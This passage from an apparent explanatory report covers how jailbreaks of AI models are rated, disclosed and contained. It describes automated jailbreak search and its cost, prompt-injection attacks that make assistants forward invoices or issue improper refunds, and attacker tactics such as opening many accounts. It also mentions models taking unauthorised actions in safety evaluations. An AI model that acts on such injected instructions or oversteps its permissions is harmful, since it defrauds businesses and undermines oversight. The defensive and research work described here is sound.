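The dispute was hard to settle because developers and governments had no shared way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Security teams rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaking will never be fully solved, so organisations need a similar standard to decide what to deal with first.

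In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary scanners can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
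| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

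Capability gain concerns expertise in breaking into computers, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate but produces work at the level of a top security expert would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it, so adding scores is roughly like multiplying the underlying risks. If each point tripled the risk, for example, two extra points would make it nine times as large.

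If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor may raise it if the model's output is alarming in itself, such as when it reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable. Other reasons are that the developer cannot quickly repair the weakness, or that attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

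Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A severity rating therefore goes out of date, and it can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. The main CVSS score for a software flaw, by contrast, is meant to stay the same over time. A team that keeps a list of rated jailbreaks would have to date each rating and recheck it whenever a strong new model appears.

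The scale's emphasis on capability gain also favours Anthropic's side of the argument about Fable 5. If other models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero, and the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of two models was CJS-0. That rating may be right, but Anthropic wrote the scale shortly after an incident in which it wanted a low rating, and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI models.

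More generally, measuring gain against existing tools could understate a jailbreak's severity. Many models can write ordinary ransomware, so a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write it might receive a low rating, even though Anthropic puts ransomware in its strictest category. Another criterion is whether the output helps experts and "not only novices", yet Anthropic's own misuse reports describe criminals with little skill doing serious damage with a model's help. Such attackers may not know how to use the scanners already available to them.

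Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also says it will set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

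### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Kumari lists four factors that closely match Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum calls this an initial release and plans to test it on different jailbreaks. It invited comments until 21 December 2026.

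*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and combines severity with likelihood. Presumably the first two factors measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. This would help a security team distinguish a dangerous technique that few people could use from a mild one available to everyone.

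The two schemes may differ on what counts as a gain in capability. In Kumari's summary, the Forum asks what "new or restricted" capability a jailbreak unlocks. If "restricted" includes anything the developer tries to block, a jailbreak that produces ordinary ransomware could score higher under the Forum's framework than under Anthropic's.

Other formulas leave out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of 10 from the share of vendors it affects (weighted 0.25), the share of models it affects (0.15), the share of subjects it works on (0.30) and the average fidelity of the answers (0.30). A technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, and works on 2 of 3 subjects with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The formula makes it easier for two assessors to agree on a score, but a widespread jailbreak could score highly even if its answers gave attackers no new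 capability.

### How automation changes a rating

Suppose a tester gets a model to write working exploits for several kinds of published flaw. Public exploit collections cover only some of these flaws. The technique works in one conversation out of 50, and each conversation takes 15 minutes of careful prompting. The tester spent two months finding the technique and has told only the developer.

An attacker who knew the technique and worked by hand would need an average of 12.5 hours to get one exploit, which comes to $500 at $40 an hour. If software conducts the conversations instead, 50 conversations of ten messages cost $25 at $0.05 a message and take almost none of the attacker's time.

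The scores below are illustrative judgements, with the Forum's factors on its scale of 0 to 3.

| Anthropic's axis / Forum's factor | Anthropic, by hand | Anthropic, automated | Forum, by hand | Forum, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain / capability gain | 2 out of 4 | 2 or 3 out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth / capability scope | Medium | Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization / ease of deployment | Low | High | 1 | 3 |
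| Discoverability / ease of discovery | Zero | Zero to high | 0 | 0 to 3 |

Automation changes ease of weaponization the most, but Anthropic's draft isn't entirely clear about how to score it. The axis measures human effort, which automation almost eliminates. But Anthropic also gives "many retries" as a reason for a low score, and the software still needs 50 conversations on average. The automated attack would therefore score low if assessors count retries and high if they count the attacker's hours. Counting hours fits the purpose of the axis better, since automated retries hardly slow an attacker down.

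Discoverability is harder to score. The tester took two months and kept the technique secret, so it scores zero under Anthropic's draft. But that secrecy protects very little if an automated search could find an equivalent technique in an afternoon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Software then combined them, and in the cyber domain the search cost an average of $24 per universal jailbreak found in Grok 4.5. The same search found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the score should depend on how well the target model resists automated search.

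Automation can raise the capability gain score. Anthropic lowers this score when only some of a model's outputs work and an expert has to pick out the working ones. If the attacker's software runs every exploit on a test machine and keeps the ones that work, the attacker no longer needs the expert.

A developer that rates jailbreaks by how hard they were for its human testers will therefore underrate some of them. Reporting the attacker's hours and computing cost alongside the rating would let later readers recalculate both when models get cheaper or better.

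### Wider access for verified defenders

Developers can avoid some of these trade-offs by finding out who is asking. In the earlier example, the very wide margin blocked 19,800 legitimate requests a day. Suppose half of the legitimate requests come from verified defenders, who get the narrow margin, while everyone else keeps the very wide one. The service then blocks 10,395 a day. If no attacker has a verified account, it still misses only 10 of the 1,000 attacks. If 50 of the attacks come through stolen verified accounts, it misses about 15.

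Anthropic gives Glasswing partners this wider access through Mythos 5. Everyone else uses Fable 5, which blocks penetration testing and exploit development even for security professionals. A small security firm outside the programme therefore has to use a weaker model for much of its work.

Trusted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else in the June withdrawal, because the export controls covered that model too. American organisations began to regain access after the approval on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to more domestic and international partners.

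OpenAI launched a two-tier access programme for security work alongside GPT-5.6 Cyber. The company's test results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that defenders need a model trained for security work, because lifting only the outer filters leaves the trained refusals in place. A stolen account with access to such a model would be worth far more to an attacker than an ordinary account, so the developer has to protect these accounts especially well.

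### Reporting a jailbreak

An outsider who discovers a jailbreak often has no good way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

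Google says jailbreaks need long-term work by people from several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe the method that produced a bad answer and no guarantee of a response. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

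Developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports. If someone later sues over harm that a model caused, a record that the company knew about the weakness could help prove negligence. This gives companies an incentive to stay silent, but a particular company's silence may have another cause, such as an overworked safety team.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to take part. Under Anthropic's terms, participants can't discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It's unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

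Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. The older custom in cybersecurity was an embargo of a few months, which gave the company time to repair the flaw before the researcher published. Secrecy before the repair protects the public, because criminals could otherwise use the jailbreak, but an NDA that still applies afterwards mostly protects the company's reputation.

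AI developers rate the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria that the researchers who report them can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release, but they dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

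Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the withdrawal, avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

The programme pays nothing, though, which may discourage the reports Anthropic needs most. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak at little expense loses little by reporting it for free. But if a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 costs more than $14,200 to find, few independent researchers could afford to look for one, while a criminal could recover the money by using or selling it. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, some finders may sell them on the black market.

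Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rating criteria, accept reports year-round and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is repaired. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company at once and pay bounties from a fund that the developers share. Both find jailbreaks and would benefit from such a system, but it has a precedent in CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers still decide whether to respond.

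## What a deploying organisation can do

A deploying organisation usually can't fix a jailbreak in a model that another company runs, and it may not hear of one until someone has used it. But it controls what the model can access. When it designs a service, it should assume that someone will eventually get past the model's safeguards, and ask what that person would gain.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this assumption is sensible. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that nothing typed into the form can become part of it. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from all the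 text so far. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with more authority than the people who can influence it. In the worst case, an attacker can use the model's tools as if they had direct access to them.

His argument is about prompt injection, but it applies at least as well to jailbreaks, where the attacker's text arrives through the channel meant for instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list also advises designing the surrounding system as if the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail.

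### Permissions and untrusted content

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries has to read the signed-in customer's orders, but it doesn't need the rest of the customer database or a refund tool. OWASP recommends limiting the number of tools, what each tool can do and what it has permission to access. For example, an email tool that can only save drafts can't send the company's invoices to a stranger.

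An organisation can also limit how long an agent has access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC recommends using temporary credentials and revoking extra access as soon as a task ends. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many people want agents for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. An agent that has to ask for access each morning is much less useful.

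David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant talking to a customer could then do only what the customer could do on the website, so a jailbreak would give the customer no new access. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have a stranger's privileges, which are close to none. This is very safe, but it could stop an agent from acting on a supplier's email, which employees often want it to do.

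The Forum describes a looser rule, based on what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most likely to leak private data if it can read that data, read untrusted content and send information outside the company. The earlier attack, in which a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward invoices, needs all three abilities. The company can stop it by accepting mail only from trusted senders, restricting what the agent can read in the mailbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses. The rule only covers leaks, so an agent that reads untrusted mail and can delete files could still do a lot of damage without sending anything.

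An agent can also leak data without using email. A web address can contain stolen data, so opening a link may give that data to whoever runs the site. Some developers therefore stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

A design called CaMeL goes further by converting the user's command into code in a restricted programming language. The program that runs this code tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the company's policies. A policy might forbid the agent from sending an invoice to an address it found in an incoming email. The Forum calls this a deterministic guarantee because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. But CaMeL mainly protects a user's command from somebody else's text. If the user is the attacker, the command itself is harmful, and only a policy that forbids the action will stop it.

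### A refund beyond the customer's entitlement

Suppose a customer buys a $300 coffee machine, keeps it, and asks the shop's assistant for a refund. The shop gives refunds only if its warehouse receives the machine within 30 days, so the customer isn't entitled to one.

If a refund rule appears only in an assistant's system prompt, and the assistant's payment tool can refund any amount on any order, only the model enforces the rule. The model will politely refuse an ordinary request for a $300 refund that breaks the rule, but a customer who jailbreaks it will get the money, because the payment system pays any amount the model enters.

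In a checked assistant, the model can only submit an order number. The payment system takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation. It checks whether the order belongs to that customer, whether the warehouse has scanned the returned machine, whether it arrived in time, and whether the shop has already paid the refund. If the request passes, the system calculates the amount itself and pays the original card. A jailbreak can make the model submit a request that fails these checks, but the payment system will reject it.

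The earlier formula for the attacker's profit, n × v − (J + R + q × L), shows the difference. In it, v is the amount taken per order and J is the cost of the jailbreak. Against the prompt-only assistant, v is $300 and J might average $2 with automated search. If a developer made the jailbreak a hundred times as expensive, J would rise to $200, but the attacker would still make $100 on the first order, before other costs, and $300 on every later order where the same jailbreak worked.

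Against the checked assistant, v is zero, so only the attacker's costs remain:

profit = −(J + R + q × L)

The attacker can't expect to profit from this fraud even if the jailbreak is free. Better automation lowers the jailbreak's cost, J, and better model safeguards raise it, but neither makes the fraud worth attempting.

| What the customer tries to get | Prompt-only assistant | Checked assistant |
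|---|---|---|
| A refund for a machine they kept | Pays if the jailbreak works | Rejects the request |
| A second refund for the same return | Pays if the jailbreak works | Rejects the request |
| A refund for a machine that "arrived broken" | Pays if the story or the jailbreak works | Passes the claim to a person |
| A written promise of a refund | The jailbreak may produce one | The jailbreak may produce one, but no money moves |

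The check has to be correct, because ordinary code can also be the weak point, as it was in Meta's account recovery tool. The check also fails if it relies on facts supplied by the model. If the model fills in the customer's identity from the conversation, an attacker can claim to be somebody else.

Code can enforce only rules about facts that the shop records, and the shop has no record of whether a machine was broken when the customer opened the box. The shop might pay claims of up to $20 without proof, which limits the value of a jailbreak to $20 per order. A dishonest customer could get the same $20 by lying, so they would have little reason to attempt a jailbreak.

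The written promise is harder to prevent because the model can produce any text. The shop can reduce confusion by showing the payment system's decision in a fixed message that the model can't edit.

### Approval, limits and logs

Some actions need a person's approval because they are hard or impossible to reverse and checking a database can't establish whether they are right. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software vendor's summary, lists human approval of consequential actions among the defences against prompt injection.

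Human approval works badly when it is needed too often. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refund requests a day and a proper review takes one minute. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours and cost about $1,333 at $40 an hour. If only the 3% above $200 need approval, one person can review them in an hour. An attacker may then keep each request just below $200, so the shop also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds.

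The Forum warns that some users click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Reviewers also need to see the order record itself, because an attacker who controls the model can make it write a reassuring summary.

For security assistants, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. Those actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. An assistant that triages alerts could then summarise them on its own, but a person would decide whether to close an alert or disconnect a machine. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions are low risk.

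Limits on use slow down automated searches for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the NCSC published advice on automated hacking tools such as ARTEX, which began as software for legitimate penetration testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommends rate limits on accounts, sessions and API tokens, the keys that programs use to identify themselves. The advice covers internet services in general, but AI assistants also face programs that can make repeated attempts all day.

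If an attack works on 1% of tries and each account is limited to 20 tries a day, an attacker with one account has about an 18% chance of success per day. With 50 accounts, the attacker gets 1,000 tries a day and is almost certain to succeed. A per-account limit therefore gives little protection if new accounts are easy to open. The NCSC also recommends slowing down account creation and sign-ups from disposable email addresses. A shop could go further and discuss refunds only with customers who have placed an order, so that an attacker would have to buy something with each new account.

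The shop can also cap the total the assistant pays out in a day. If a normal day's refunds come to $4,000, a cap of $5,000 limits the loss even if the payment check has a bug. But an attacker who reaches the cap delays everyone else's refunds until the next day.

Logs can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. David C suggests recording tool calls and perhaps the model's full input and output, and watching especially for failed calls. The checked refund assistant produces this evidence automatically, because the payment system can record every request it rejects. An honest customer might cause one or two rejections, but ten in an hour from one account are worth investigating. With the prompt-only assistant, the failed attempts are scattered through ordinary conversation, and the successful one looks like any other refund.

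Full logs also contain a lot of personal information about customers. The Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy among the problems that still need research.

The NCSC's November advice includes tripwires, fake resources that no legitimate user would have a reason to touch. A shop could add a fictitious order to its database and raise an alarm whenever the assistant tries to open it. Tripwires also use up an automated attacker's time and limited attempts. The centre also advises keeping error messages uninformative, because the attacker's software uses them to decide what to try next. A shop can't make every message uninformative, because honest customers need to know why they didn't get their money, but it can tell them that the machine hasn't arrived without revealing which patterns its fraud checks look for.

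Logs don't stop a payment that has already gone through. After AI models took unauthorised actions during safety evaluations, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly said that detection after the fact would not be enough. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. It also quotes Harshil Parikh, of the software security company Checkmarx, who says someone must be able to do this "without a meeting".

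The switch has to close the chat window and also cancel any queued payments, scheduled tasks or credentials that would stay active after the conversation ends, like the reset links that Meta had to cancel. The organisation also needs another way to serve its customers while the agent is off, or managers will hesitate to use the switch.

### What add-on filters contribute

A deploying organisation can run its own classifier on the model's inputs or outputs. The Forum says such filters can reduce attackers' success rates, but that a company should not rely on detection alone. David C is wary of any filter that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. He tells buyers to avoid products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce it. Marking outside content as data before the model reads it is cheaper,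 and Microsoft found that it makes injection harder.

Neither the Forum's brief nor David C's article reports how many attacks these filters stop or how many harmless requests they block. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most automated attacks and added a few refusals, but those results are only a rough guide for a shop that buys a filter. The classifiers screened for weapons-related content, whereas an attempt at refund fraud can read much like an ordinary complaint.

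Suppose, however, that a filter blocked 0.38% of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations, matching the extra refusals from Anthropic's first practical version, and that all 38 blocked customers were honest. If each needed five minutes of an employee's time, the filter would cost about $127 a day, plus the price of running it. If it also stopped nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have worked, the average cost of a jailbreak would rise from $2 to $20, which would hardly discourage an attacker who expected $300 from the prompt-only assistant.

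The filter has no improper refunds to prevent when the assistant is checked, but it could still reduce abusive replies, free use of the company's computing, and leaks from documents the assistant has to read. Filters are most useful for these problems, where a simple rule in code can't tell a good output from a bad one. But a filter that resembles the developer's classifier will probably miss many of the same attacks.

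### Testing the whole application

Published jailbreak scores usually come from tests of a model without the organisation's instructions, tools and payment checks. Testers should instead attack a complete copy of the service, with invented customers and fake money, using conversations of several messages. The copy also makes success easy to judge, because an attack has worked if fake money leaves an account when it shouldn't, whatever the model said. The test has to run until every queued task has finished, since the payment may happen several steps after the attack.

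Testers should start by attacking the payment system directly, as if they already controlled the model. They can request refunds for another customer's order, a machine that was never returned, and a late return, and can send two simultaneous requests for the same refund. These tests need only a few dozen cases, cost almost nothing, and cover the worst outcome that David C describes. A weakness in the payment system matters more than how many requests the model refuses.

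Testing the model itself takes more attempts, because the same attack can fail once and work the next time. Before they begin, the testers should state their attempt budget and what counts as one attempt. For the shop, an attempt might be one conversation of up to ten messages, with a budget of 300 conversations.

Suppose the testers' software gets its first improper refund from the prompt-only assistant on the 40th conversation. A single run gives a very imprecise estimate of the average number of conversations needed. If every conversation has the same independent chance of success, the 95% interval for that average is about 11 to 1,600. If ten separate runs take 400 conversations in total, the average is still 40, but the interval narrows to roughly 24 to 83. The software must start each run without any record of what worked in earlier ones.

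At $0.05 a message, 40 conversations of ten messages cost $20, which the testers can report alongside the number of attempts. They should also report any run that used up its budget without success as "more than 300", because leaving those runs out would make the assistant look easier to attack than it is.

Often there is no failure at all, and then the rule of three gives a limit on the true failure rate. The highest failure rate p that would still give n clean, independent tests 5% of the time satisfies

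(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean tests, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A success rate of 1% would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of at least one success. To be confident that this attacker's chance is no more than 5%, the testers would need about 5,840 tests with no successful attack. At $0.50 per conversation, that comes to $2,920. A company can afford this for an assistant that handles payments, though perhaps not after every small change.

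The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote ten scripts and ran each one 30 times, they have 300 results from only ten ideas. For attacks based on new ideas, the evidence is closer to ten tests than to 300, and with ten tests the rule gives a limit of about 30%. Either way, the limit applies only to the kind of attack they tried. Three hundred clean tests with fixed prompts provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to each reply, and none about instructions hidden in a customer's uploaded receipt.

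The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its reasoning setting, the system prompt, a tool or a filter. It can reuse attacks that worked before, but has to run each one several times. If an attack works 29% of the time, as Gautam and colleagues' prompts did on one model, a single try misses it 71% of the time, while ten independent tries all miss it only about 3% of the time. Chance could also easily explain a small difference between versions, such as an increase from 3 failures in 300 tests to 6.

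Smaller companies may have to hire someone to do this testing. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for firms that test systems built on language models. Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but the client still needs to ask how many attempts the tester makes and which types of attack it uses. According to the Forum, many problems in agent security have no standard benchmarks or test methods, so the results of two competent firms could be impossible to compare.

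### How the official guidance compares

The NCSC, OWASP and the Frontier Model Forum agree that the main aim is to limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds. They differ in how cautious they are and how far their work has progressed.

| Body | Main guidance for deploying organisations | View of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC | Least privilege, small pilots, monitoring, and a named person who can stop the system | If the system can't tolerate the risk, it may be the wrong place for a language model |
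| OWASP | Fewer tools and permissions, request quotas, isolation from internal networks | Design for an eventual bypass |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fixed limits outside the model, with filters and human oversight in addition | Weigh security against usability |
| NIST | Control sets for assistants and agents still in preparation | None specific to assistants or agents yet |

The NCSC is the most cautious of the four. Its guidance on agents says that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The guidance summarises a longer report that the NCSC wrote with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, calling for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running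 a program in a closed environment that restricts which other systems it can reach. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, auditability and interruptibility.

The Forum's members sell the models, so they have a commercial reason to worry about controls that make agents less useful. But usability does matter, because employees who find an approved agent too restrictive may switch to one that nobody monitors. The Forum also openly acknowledges the weaknesses of its members' products and advises against relying on detection alone.

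NIST has the least to offer a deploying organisation so far. It plans "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the overlays for assistants and agents as proposed. (The project was called COSAiS until an executive order directed US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, schedules the final versions for 2027.

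NIST has also asked companies and researchers for case studies and recommendations on securing agents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies. In the meantime, the Forum considers NIST's existing frameworks relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, such as its networks and user accounts.

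OWASP's 2026 list draws on thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says in a release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that experts and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, or giving a model too much power to act. That supports the case for least privilege. But incident records alone can't show how many failures a particular control would have prevented.

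Some controls need such evidence more than others. A correctly written payment check will reject an improper refund however the attacker manipulates the model, and no experiment is needed to show this. The value of human approval, filters and monitoring depends on how often people or models make mistakes, so it has to be measured. The Forum says the effect of user fatigue on human oversight still needs study. A company could start by slipping a few simulated fraudulent refund requests into its approval queue and counting how many its staff approve.
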